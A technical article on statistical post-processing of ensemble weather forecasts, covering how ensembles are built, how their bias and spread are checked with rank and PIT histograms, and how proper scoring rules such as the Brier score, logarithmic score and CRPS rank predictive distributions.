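# Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts, and the Bayesian methods used for it

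## What an ensemble forecast is and why it needs correction

An ensemble forecast is a set of model forecasts for the same place and future time, made with slightly different starting conditions or models. Each forecast in the set is called a member, and the lead time is the interval between the start of the forecast and the time it is for. The share of members that predict an event is usually a poor estimate of its probability. For example, if 30 of 50 members predict more than a centimetre of rain tomorrow, that does not reliably mean a 60% chance of that much rain. Statistical post-processing compares past ensembles with what happened, and uses the results to turn today's ensemble into a probability distribution that people can trust.

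Correction can change a forecast probability considerably. Suppose 50 members for tomorrow's maximum temperature average 28 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. About one member in 50 then exceeds 30 °C, so the raw ensemble (the members exactly as the forecasting model produced them) gives a 2% chance of exceeding that temperature. Now suppose that in past forecasts for this station the ensemble mean was 1 °C too cool on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 2 °C. A normal distribution corrected for both, with mean 29 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, gives a 31% chance of exceeding 30 °C.

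The ensemble in the example has two faults. The first is bias, the average error of the ensemble mean. The second is underdispersion, which means that the members are too close together. Their spread should match the size of the ensemble mean's errors, but here it is only half that. Raw weather ensembles are often underdispersed.

The same faults occur outside weather forecasting. A river model driven by an ensemble of rainfall forecasts carries their bias into its predictions and adds errors of its own. Seasonal climate forecasts are also harder to correct, because each year adds only one winter to the record. In wind power forecasts, errors in wind speed become errors in power, and their size depends on how the turbine responds to wind. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, count hydrologists, climatologists and engineers among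 the people now developing corrections.

### How forecasters build an ensemble

A weather forecast starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Data assimilation produces this estimate by combining recent observations with an earlier short forecast. Observations are sparse and noisy, so the analysis is always somewhat wrong, and small errors grow until the forecast has no skill. The oldest way to make an ensemble is therefore to run the model from several slightly different starting conditions.

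Choosing the perturbations is difficult. According to the *IFS Documentation* (2026) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the model's state has around a billion dimensions, while the ensemble has only 50 perturbed members. Random perturbations could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow quickly. A small spread could then mean either that the weather is predictable that day or that the perturbations missed the instability.

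ECMWF combines two methods to represent uncertainty in the starting conditions. It repeats the data assimilation 50 times, adding random noise to the observations in line with their estimated errors, which gives 50 different analyses. It then adds combinations of singular vectors, the patterns of small change that grow most over a set period, here 48 hours. The repeated assimilations sample errors that have already grown, while the singular vectors sample structures likely to dominate the error from about the second day on. ECMWF includes the singular vectors because, in its experiments, the repeated assimilations did not yet sample the initial uncertainty reliably by themselves, though in principle they should. The ensemble's spread therefore depends partly on engineering choices, even before any statistical correction.

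Perturbing the starting conditions does not account for errors in the model itself. No weather model resolves individual clouds or turbulent eddies, so models represent their effects with simplified formulas called parametrizations. Varying these formulas at random is a second way to create differences between members. ECMWF's present scheme perturbs 27 elements of the formulas, covering processes that include convection, cloud, radiation, turbulence and mountain drag. The random patterns it uses persist for days and extend over a thousand kilometres or more. This captures some of the random error in the parametrized processes, but a process missing from the model is still missing from every member. And because the scheme anchors each perturbation to the standard value, a wrong standard value will tend to bias all the members in the same direction.

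Comparing ensembles from several models gives some idea of the error that comes from model structure. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes a shared archive of ensembles from 13 forecasting centres, which differ in their models, their data assimilation and how they represent uncertainty. But the 13 centres are not a random sample of all possible models, and a weakness common to all of them, such as sparse observations in some region, will not appear as disagreement between their forecasts.

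Forecasts and users' needs also differ in scale, which none of these methods addresses. A model forecasts an average over a grid box several kilometres wide, but the user wants the temperature at one station at the bottom of a valley. Estimating the difference requires comparing the forecasts with observations from that station.

### From corrected single forecasts to ensembles

Forecasters were correcting model output statistically well before they had ensembles. Klein and colleagues in 1959 fitted regressions between observed quantities, for instance between the large-scale weather pattern and the temperature at a station, and then put the model's forecast of the pattern into the equation as if it were perfect. This approach, "perfect prog", cannot remove the model's own bias, because no model forecasts go into the fitting. Model output statistics, which Glahn and Lowry described in 1972,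 relates the observations to past forecasts from the model itself. In its simplest form the equation is

y = a + b·f + e

where y is the observation, f the model's forecast, a and b the coefficients to estimate, and e the remaining error. A constant bias goes into a, and a tendency to exaggerate departures from normal makes b smaller than one. The US National Weather Service issued its first forecasts of this kind in 1968.

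The regression also gives probabilities, since the past values of e show how far off the corrected forecast tends to be. In the basic version, the distribution has the same width every day, whether the atmosphere is settled or a storm is forming upstream, while the width of an ensemble changes with the weather.

Edward Epstein proposed in 1969 that forecasters should predict the mean and variance of the atmosphere's state instead of a single state. Cecil Leith showed in 1974 that a modest number of separate model runs could estimate these adequately, provided the runs were a representative sample of the states the atmosphere might be in. Much of post-processing deals with sets of runs that don't meet this condition.

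Computers took nearly two decades to become powerful enough to run ensembles operationally. ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction began doing so in 1992, followed by Canada in 1995 and Australia in 1998. The first ECMWF ensembles perturbed only the starting conditions, because errors there were thought to matter most. ECMWF added random variations in the model physics in October 1998.

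Statisticians then began combining the two traditions. In 2003 Roulston and Smith replaced each ensemble member with a small distribution. In 2004 Bremnes estimated selected quantiles of the forecast distribution directly, and Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann let the width of a regression forecast depend on the ensemble's spread. Two methods from 2005 became standard starting points: a regression on the ensemble's mean and variance, and a weighted mixture of distributions centred on the corrected members.

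### The ensembles now in operation

ECMWF now runs two kinds of ensemble. The older kind comes from its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which solves the equations of atmospheric physics. It currently has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control, run on a grid of about 9 km out to 15 days (ECMWF user guide, *Medium Range Ensemble*). On average each perturbed member is less accurate than the control, because perturbing a best estimate generally makes it worse, so the members are valuable as a set rather than individually. The newer kind, AIFS ENS, is a neural network trained on decades of past analyses and developed from a research model named AIFS-CRPS. Its members differ because random noise is injected into the network (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). The first version was trained to minimize a score for whole distributions rather than the squared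 error of a single forecast. It went into operation on 1 July 2025 and was replaced by version 2 on 12 May 2026, the day the IFS moved to its current version, Cycle 50r1 (ECMWF, 2026). Version 2 runs four times a day out to 15 days on a grid of about 31 km.

The machine-learned ensemble still depends on the physics-based system for its starting conditions. In 2026, the new IFS cycle produced more accurate analyses, but AIFS forecasts that started from them got markedly worse and recovered only after AIFS was retrained on the new analyses, according to the research update by ECMWF's Tony McNally in the slide set *ECMWF Updates* (2026).

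Both kinds of ensemble still need post-processing. Lang and Magnusson report that the first AIFS ENS had too much spread for a range of upper-air variables. The physics-based system can also have too much spread, and ECMWF's *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* lists a revision meant to reduce it in near-surface wind. A correction must therefore be able to narrow an ensemble as well as widen it.

### What a good correction aims for

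Post-processing produces a predictive distribution, which *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes as a probability distribution over future quantities or events. For temperature, this distribution gives the probability of staying below any threshold, such as 25 °C or 30 °C.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the usual statement of the aim, which is to maximize the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. Calibration, which many meteorologists call reliability, is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often events occur. For example, it should rain on about 60% of the occasions when the stated chance of rain is 60%. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes.

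A forecast should be sharp as well as calibrated. Consider a town where it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every day. This forecast from climatology, the distribution of past observations, is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and rain falls at those frequencies, so it rains on 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of days overall. Both are calibrated, but the second is much more useful to somebody planning to pour concrete. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the first forecaster's average penalty is 0.21 and the second's is 0.09. A third forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% is sharper than either, but is calibrated only if always right, so calibration has to take priority over sharpness.

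The sharpness principle is less settled in theory than its popularity suggests. Gneiting and colleagues proposed it as a conjecture. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, proved a weak form but noted that a strong form had not yet been properly formulated. In the example used to motivate the principle, standard calibration checks cannot tell an ideal forecaster from several inferior ones. Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that some features of this example are unrealistic.

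Autocalibration is a stricter kind of calibration, which requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions follow that distribution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that for autocalibrated forecasts, minimizing the average loss is the same as maximizing sharpness. The first two rain forecasters are an example. Real corrected ensembles are only approximately calibrated, so the principle serves as a guide to what to look for, and comparing two imperfect forecasts requires a score that reflects both calibration and sharpness.

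### Allowing for uncertain parameters

Every correction has parameters to estimate. In the temperature example, these were the average error of 1 °C and the standard deviation of 2 °C around it. Both came from a finite archive, so they are uncertain. A plug-in forecast, such as the 31% above, uses the estimates as if they were the true values.

The Bayesian alternative needs a few terms. Write θ for the parameters and D for the training data, meaning the past forecasts and observations. The likelihood, p(D | θ), measures how probable the past observations are for a given choice of parameters. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over the parameters that expresses what the forecaster thinks before seeing the archive, perhaps that a bias of 1 °C is plausible and one of 15 °C is not. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product to give the posterior, the distribution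 of the parameters in light of the data:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

To forecast a new observation y from today's ensemble x, one averages the forecasts from all parameter values, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

A plug-in forecast is p(y | x, θ̂), with a single estimate θ̂ in place of the average.

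Suppose the archive in the temperature example holds only ten days, the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the prior is the standard one that favours no particular bias or scale. The posterior predictive distribution is then a Student t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. It is still centred on 29 °C, but it is wider than the plug-in forecast and has heavier tails. The chance of passing 30 °C rises only from 31% to 32%, while the chance of passing 35 °C rises about sevenfold, from 0.13% to 0.94%. Over many such ten-day archives, the plug-in forecast's nominal 90% interval would contain the observed temperature only 85% of the time. With hundred-day archives the figure would be 89.5%, and the choice between the two forecasts would no longer matter for most purposes.

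## Checking a raw ensemble for bias and wrong spread

Checking a raw ensemble requires an archive that pairs past ensembles with the observations for the same place and time. Each check should use a single lead time, because bias and spread both change with lead time. The usual checks are the mean error, the rank histogram, the coverage of the ensemble's range, and a comparison of the spread with the error of the ensemble mean.

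### Mean error

The mean error is the average of the ensemble mean minus the observation. In the earlier temperature example, it was −1 °C, and the errors had a standard deviation of 2 °C. With that much scatter, 100 independent days are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.4 °C.

A single average can hide biases that cancel out. An ensemble that is 2 °C too warm every winter and 2 °C too cool every summer has a mean error of about zero over the year. Forecasters therefore compute the mean error separately for each station and season, and for high and low forecasts. If the members come from different models, forecasters also need to compute it for each member.

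### Ranks, coverage and the shape of the histogram

The next check uses only the order of the values. The observation's rank is its position when it is sorted with the K ensemble members from lowest to highest. Rank 1 means it lies below every member, and rank K + 1 means it lies above them all. In *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues give an example from Packwood, Washington, in June 2000. Five members predicted 283.9, 284.5, 290.0, 290.6 and 291.7 kelvin, and the observed temperature was 292.6 kelvin, so the rank was 6. A rank histogram counts how often each rank occurs over the whole archive.

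The expected counts follow from a short argument. Members are exchangeable if they are statistically indistinguishable, so that swapping their labels changes nothing. If the ensemble is also calibrated, the observation behaves like one more member. Every ordering of the K + 1 values is then equally likely, and each rank has probability 1/(K + 1). The observation falls outside the ensemble's range only at the lowest and highest ranks, so

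P(observation inside the range) = 1 − 2/(K + 1) = (K − 1)/(K + 1)

The observation should fall within the range of a good ensemble 4/6 of the time (66.7%) with 5 members and 49/51 of the time (96.1%) with 50, so it falls outside the range of a good five-member ensemble one time in three. These figures don't depend on the shape of the distribution, but they assume no ties. Rainfall has many ties, because several members and the observation are often all zero, and the usual remedy is to break them at random.

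A full predictive distribution has no members to rank, so forecasters use the probability integral transform, or PIT. This is the value of the predictive distribution function F at the observation y:

PIT = F(y)

If the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with mean 29 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and 31 °C occurs, the PIT is 0.84, the forecast probability of 31 °C or lower. When the forecast distribution is correct, the chance that the PIT is below any u between 0 and 1 is u, so PIT values from good forecasts spread evenly over that range. Gneiting and colleagues, in their 2007 paper on calibration and sharpness, find 10 or 20 histogram bins generally adequate. With 20 bins, the share of PIT values in the middle 18 is the coverage of the central 90% interval.

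Rank and PIT histograms are interpreted the same way. A U shape usually means the distributions are too narrow, because too many observations land near or beyond their ends. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope indicates bias. If the forecasts are too cool, observations tend to rank high and the histogram climbs to the right. Bias and wrong spread can also occur together. In the temperature example, with 50 normally distributed members, about 27% of observations would lie above the whole ensemble and 6% below it, when each share should be 2%.

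The U shape can also come from conditional bias, meaning a bias that varies with the situation, as Hamill (2001) points out in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. An ensemble that is too warm in winter and too cool in summer would fill the low ranks in winter and the high ranks in summer. Widening it would flatten the histogram without removing the biases, so a separate histogram for each season is useful before judging the spread.

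Chance also makes histograms uneven. With 50 members and 102 days at one station, each rank should hold two observations on average, but even with a perfect ensemble, several ranks would typically be empty and a few would hold five or more. Merging the 51 ranks into 17 groups of three makes the histogram less noisy. Adding stations helps less than adding the same number of independent cases, because neighbouring stations share the same weather. A significance test needs cases far enough apart in space and time to count as independent, as Hamill also notes.

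### Comparing spread with error

Ranks show that a spread is wrong but not by how much. For that, suppose that on a given day the members and the observation are independent draws from one distribution with variance v. The mean of K members varies around the centre of the distribution with variance v/K, and the observation varies around it with variance v. The expected squared difference between the two is therefore v + v/K. Averaged over many days, a calibrated ensemble should satisfy

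mean squared error of the ensemble mean = (K + 1)/K × average ensemble variance

Here the variance of each ensemble has K − 1 in its denominator. The spread is the square root of the average variance, and averaging the standard deviations instead would give a smaller value. The factor (K + 1)/K is 1.2 for 5 members and 1.02 for 50.

Measured forecast errors also include bias and observation error, which would look like missing spread. Rodwell, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability in ensemble data assimilation*, set out a budget that divides the squared error into bias, ensemble variance, observation error and a residual. In the temperature example, the mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. Subtracting the squared bias of 1 leaves 4. If the observation errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, subtracting their variance of 0.25 leaves 3.75. The ensemble variance of 1 accounts for only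 1.02 of this. To account for all of it, the variance would have to be about 3.7 times as large, which means about 1.9 times the spread.

### The University of Washington ensemble

Between January and June 2000, the University of Washington ran a five-member ensemble over the Pacific Northwest on 102 days. All five members used the same regional model, MM5, on grids of 36 and 12 km, but took their starting and boundary conditions from different sources. Three used conditions from systems at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, one from the Canadian Meteorological Centre and one from the US Navy. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, reports that 56,489 temperature and 16,015 sea-level pressure observations were available to check the ensemble. The forecasts were interpolated to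 each station from the four surrounding grid points.

In the 48-hour forecasts that Raftery and colleagues examined, the range of the five ensemble members contained 29% of the observed temperatures and 54% of the observed pressures. If the ensemble had been calibrated, the range would have contained 66.7%. Both rank histograms were U-shaped. The 66.7% is only an approximate benchmark because the members were distinguishable and the three from the National Centers for Environmental Prediction were very highly correlated, but this cannot explain a shortfall of this size.

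Removing the bias did not fix the spread. In the 39-day test period used by Gneiting and colleagues, correcting each member separately raised temperature coverage only from 28.7% to 31.1%. It lowered pressure coverage from 53.9% to 40.7%, as the average range shrank from 3.9 to 2.8 millibars. The members had been biased by different amounts, and those differences had widened the raw ensemble's range.

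The corrected temperature members had an average range of 2.4 K. The range of five normal values averages 2.33 standard deviations, so this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.05 K. The mean of the corrected members had a root-mean-square error of 2.95 K. A five-member ensemble with the right spread for that error would have a standard deviation of 2.95/√1.2, or 2.7 K. By this rough estimate, the spread was about 40% of what it should have been.

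Even so, the ensemble's spread gave some information about its errors. For each day, Raftery and colleagues averaged the ensemble range and the absolute error of the ensemble mean over the region. The correlation between the two averages was 0.42 for pressure, which was highly significant, and 0.18 for temperature, which is weak and, with about 100 days of data, only borderline significant.

An ensemble's spread can correlate with the size of its errors and still give poor coverage, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C on quiet days and 4 °C on stormy days, while the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.5 °C and 1 °C. The spread doubles on stormy days, as it should, but is always four times too small. Raftery and colleagues simulated a similar ensemble, whose ranges were a quarter as wide as they should have been and contained 22.8% of the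 observations. Multiplying every spread by four would correct the coverage without changing the correlation.

There is also a physical reason. The Washington members sampled uncertainty in the starting and boundary conditions, which varies from day to day, but they shared one model and so left out most of its errors. The part they captured produced the correlation, and the part they missed made the ensemble too narrow. (Bayesian model averaging turns this into a formula with one variance term for each part.)

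Nor does a low correlation prove that an ensemble is bad. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, note that even a perfect ensemble need not have a high one. If the right spread is the same every day, the correlation is zero. If the spread does vary, each day still supplies just one error, which may be small by luck when the uncertainty is large. For normal errors and a perfectly known spread whose standard deviation is c times its average, the correlation between spread and absolute error in single forecasts is

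r = 0.80 c / √(c² + 0.36)

With c = 0.3 this gives 0.36, and r can never exceed 0.80. Averaging over a region removes some of the chance variation and raises the correlation. In the Washington pressure forecasts, the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was 0.33 for single forecasts and 0.52 for daily averages. The 0.52 differs from the 0.42 above because the measures of spread and error differ. A better check is to sort the forecasts into groups by spread and compare the average variance with the mean squared error in each group.

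### When a flat histogram misleads

A calibrated ensemble has a flat histogram, but a flat histogram does not establish that an ensemble is useful, or even right on any particular day. Gneiting and colleagues showed this in 2007 with a simulation. Each day has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both have flat PIT histograms, but the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are 4.65 units wide, while the ideal forecaster's are 3.29.

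Every forecast in Hamill's example is wrong. In the version by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster picks at random among three distributions, one centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one centred correctly but with variance 1.69 instead of 1. The outcome falls in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution 21.7% of the time when the forecast is too high, 3.7% when it is too low and 4.8% when it is too wide. The average is 10.1%, close to the 10% expected from a calibrated forecast. The opposite biases alone would produce a U-shaped histogram, but the overly wide forecasts fill in its middle.

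These examples show the differences between several meanings of calibration. Marginal calibration requires the average of the forecast distributions to match the overall distribution of observations. Probabilistic calibration requires PIT values to be uniform over the archive. Conditional calibration requires the forecasts to be right within groups of occasions, such as winter days or days when μ is positive. Gneiting and colleagues express the same idea as complete calibration, which requires calibration in every subsequence of the forecasts. The table adds a fourth forecaster from their paper, who gets the sign of μ wrong.

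| Forecaster | Distribution issued (mean, variance) | Marginal | Probabilistic | Conditional on μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | (μ, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | (0, 2) | yes | yes | no |
| Hamill's | (μ + ½, 1), (μ − ½, 1) or (μ, 1.69) | no | very nearly | no |
| Sign reversed | (−μ, 1) | yes | no | no |

Comparing the average forecast distribution with the observed one would show that Hamill's forecaster issues forecasts that are too spread out in the long run, but it would not reveal the climatological forecaster's fault. To find that fault, one has to split the archive by the sign of μ. On days when μ is positive, 75% of outcomes lie above the climatological forecaster's median. Nobody observes μ in practice, so forecasters split the archive by season, weather pattern or the ensemble mean.

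The spread–error comparison has the same weakness. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, simulated 50-member ensembles that were unbiased, had flat rank histograms and satisfied the spread–error formula, although each member's long-run variance was four times that of the truth. The members exaggerated every departure from normal. With the parameters they used, when the ensemble mean was 3 units above normal, the truth averaged only about 1.6 above. The ensemble also predicted extreme events far too often. They recommend checking, at each location and lead time, whether the members and the truth have the same long-run mean and variance, and whether two members correlate with each other as strongly as a member does with the truth. Many forecasting centres tune their ensembles on spread and error alone, which they show can make the forecasts worse.

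### Observation error and the gap between grid cell and station

All these checks treat the observation as the truth. If it contains an error with variance σ², observations scatter around a perfect ensemble with variance v + σ² instead of v, and more of them fall outside the ensemble's range. Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, tested this with the Lorenz model, three equations with chaotic solutions. Their ensemble had exactly the right spread, but noise in the observations made its rank histogram strongly U-shaped, almost indistinguishable from that of an ensemble with too little spread. Adding noise of the same size to every member made the histogram flat again.

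In a comparison of ECMWF wave forecasts with measurements from buoys and platforms, more than 25% of wave heights at three days ahead fell outside the range of the 51 forecasts, compared with the 3.8% expected from a reliable ensemble. Adding noise to each member to represent observation error, with a standard deviation of 12% of the wave height, reduced the figure to below 10%. Observation error therefore explained most of the excess, but the ensemble was still too narrow. Observation error usually has the largest effect at short lead times, when the ensemble's spread is small.

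The difference in scale between a grid cell and a station adds another error. Part of this error is constant and appears as bias, as when a station is higher than the model's terrain. The rest varies, for example when a valley fills with cold air on a clear night or a shower misses the rain gauge. An ensemble of grid-cell averages can't contain this variation even if the model is perfect.

Checking forecasts against analyses avoids the difference in scale, but an analysis isn't independent of the forecasts. ECMWF's initial perturbations were symmetric around the analysis, so the analysis always lay in the middle of the ensemble at the start. Saetra and colleagues suggest that this affects the histograms up to about day 1.

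Gneiting and colleagues added observation noise to the members of the Washington ensemble, and the rank histograms hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because observation errors would need a standard deviation of about 2.7 K to explain the whole gap between spread and error in the bias-corrected temperatures, far more than a working thermometer produces. Because the region is mountainous, differences between grid cells and stations may explain some of the gap.

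Whether to remove these effects depends on the purpose. Someone evaluating the weather model should allow for them, so that they are not counted as model error. But a forecast for a particular station should include the variation between grid cell and station in its predictive distribution, because that variation is part of the weather people there will experience.

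## Scoring a predictive distribution

Histograms and spread–error comparisons each check one property of a forecast. Two imperfect forecasts may do well on different checks, so ranking them requires a single number for each. A scoring rule S(F, y) gives a number for each pair of predictive distribution F and observation y, and forecasters compare the averages over many occasions. Lower scores are better here, but some of the literature reverses the sign, including the standard reference, Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal article 2007).

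### Proper and improper scores

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 60%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The expected penalty is

0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance of occurring and reports a probability p. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), the expected penalty is 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the penalty is the squared difference, the expected penalty is (p − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is smallest at p = 0.6, so the forecaster does best by reporting 60%.

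A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. If the observation Y has distribution G, this means that

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every forecast F

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. The squared error of the forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same score, however wide it is.

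Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea of propriety to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They credit John McCarthy with first stating it clearly in 1956.

Propriety matters even when no forecaster is trying to game the score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives the example of choosing a model's parameters by their score, where an improper score leads to the wrong parameters. Gneiting and Raftery demonstrated this with the University of Washington's 48-hour pressure forecasts. They placed a normal distribution around each ensemble mean, with a standard deviation r times that of the five members, and looked for the r with the best average score over 16,015 observations. The ensemble mean's root-mean-square error was 1.55 times the spread, so r should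 be above 1. The best r was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four strictly proper scores. It was 0.05 under one improper score, the forecast density at the observed pressure, and 0.02 under another, the forecast probability of a pressure within 1 millibar of the observed one. Both improper scores therefore favored near-certain forecasts, although the ensemble was already too narrow. The second score looks sensible, and meteorologists had used it to assess ensembles.

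### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference from the rain example:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Brier's original version adds the same term for the event not happening, which doubles the value, so published figures can differ by a factor of two. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

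The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened: −ln p if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. For a continuous quantity, the forecast density f takes the place of the probability:

logarithmic score = −ln f(y)

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The two scores differ most when a confident forecast fails. If the day stays dry after a 90% forecast of rain, the Brier score is 0.81 and the logarithmic score is 2.30. After a 99% forecast, the scores are 0.98 and 4.61. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit and is infinite if a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens. One of the solar flare forecasts compared in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) had an infinite average logarithmic score.

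The Brier and logarithmic scores also differ in how they weight users' decisions. Suppose that users take precautions when the forecast probability of an event exceeds c, the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score weights all values of c equally, whereas the logarithmic score weights them in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)). The logarithmic score therefore gives a user who acts at a probability of 1% about 25 times as much weight as one who acts at 50%.

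### The continuous ranked probability score

A temperature forecast gives a probability for every threshold, and it may be good at 25 °C but poor at 35 °C. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds. At threshold t, the forecast probability of staying at or below t is F(t), and the outcome is 1{y ≤ t}, which equals 1 if y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. The score is

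CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the same units as the observation y. If the forecast is a single value x, the integrand in the score's definition is 1 between x and y and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS equals the absolute error |x − y|. The average CRPS of a predictive distribution is therefore directly comparable with the mean absolute error of a single-valued forecast.

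The proof that the CRPS is proper uses the expected Brier score. If Y has distribution function G, then 1{Y ≤ t} equals 1 with probability G(t), and so

E[(F(t) − 1{Y ≤ t})²] = (F(t) − G(t))² + G(t)(1 − G(t))

Integrating over all thresholds gives

E[CRPS(F, Y)] = ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt + ∫ G(t)(1 − G(t)) dt

The forecast affects only the first integral, which is never negative and is zero when F = G, so the CRPS is proper. If F and G differ at one point, they differ over a whole interval, because distribution functions are continuous from the right. The first integral is then positive, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with finite means. The second integral is the expected score of a perfect forecast.

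A second form of the CRPS is often easier to compute:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from F. To show that the forms agree, we write F for F(t) and H for 1{y ≤ t}. A threshold t lies between X and y with probability F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H, and the integral of this over t is E|X − y|. It lies between X and X′ with probability 2F(1 − F), so ½ E|X − X′| is the integral of F(1 − F). Subtracting the second integrand from the first gives F² − 2FH + H, which equals (F − H)² because H is always 0 or 1.

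The first term is the average distance between the draws and the observation. The second reduces this penalty by an amount that grows with the spread of the draws. Without it, the best forecast would be a single value at the median, however uncertain the weather was.

For a normal distribution the integral has a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function,

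CRPS = σ { z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π }

Formulas like this let forecasters fit a correction by minimizing the CRPS directly.

### Choosing between the CRPS and the logarithmic score

Suppose the forecast is normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and 23 °C occurs. Then z = 1.5, and the CRPS is 2 × (1.5 × 0.866 + 0.259 − 0.564) = 1.99 °C. The logarithmic score is 1.61 + 1.13 = 2.74. An overconfident forecast with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 °C has a CRPS of 2.44 °C and a logarithmic score of 5.42. The table adds a forecast that is too wide and gives each forecast's expected scores if temperatures are normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C.

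| Forecast standard deviation | CRPS at 23 °C | Logarithmic score at 23 °C | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2.44 | 5.42 | 1.22 | 2.92 |
| 2 °C | 1.99 | 2.74 | 1.13 | 2.11 |
| 4 °C | 1.79 | 2.59 | 1.31 | 2.43 |

When 23 °C occurs, the widest forecast has the best score by either measure, because the observation happened to fall well away from the centre. A single day's score is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The correct forecast has the lowest expected score by both measures, because both are proper.

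Of the wrong forecasts, the narrow one has the better CRPS and the wide one has the better logarithmic score, and more data would not resolve this difference. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score has to follow from the purpose of the forecast.

The scores disagree mainly because they treat large errors differently. If 26 °C occurs instead of 23 °C, the overconfident forecast's CRPS rises from 2.44 to 5.44, but its logarithmic score rises from 5.42 to 18.92. For large errors, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error and the logarithmic score in proportion to its square. Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS for this reason in their 2005 paper on the Washington ensemble, though they reported both scores. In Gneiting and Raftery's pressure experiment, the best multiplier was largest under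 the logarithmic score, at 2.41, because the five members almost coincided on some occasions and only a large multiplier kept those few cases from dominating the average.

Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the use. An engineer using forecasts to protect a dam may want a severe penalty for nearly ruling out a flood that then happens. But if the archive contains faulty readings, a few of them can determine how the forecasts rank.

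The scores also differ in whether they are local, meaning that they depend on the forecast only through its density at the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. He also showed that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that is local. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* also argues for requiring locality as well as strict propriety.

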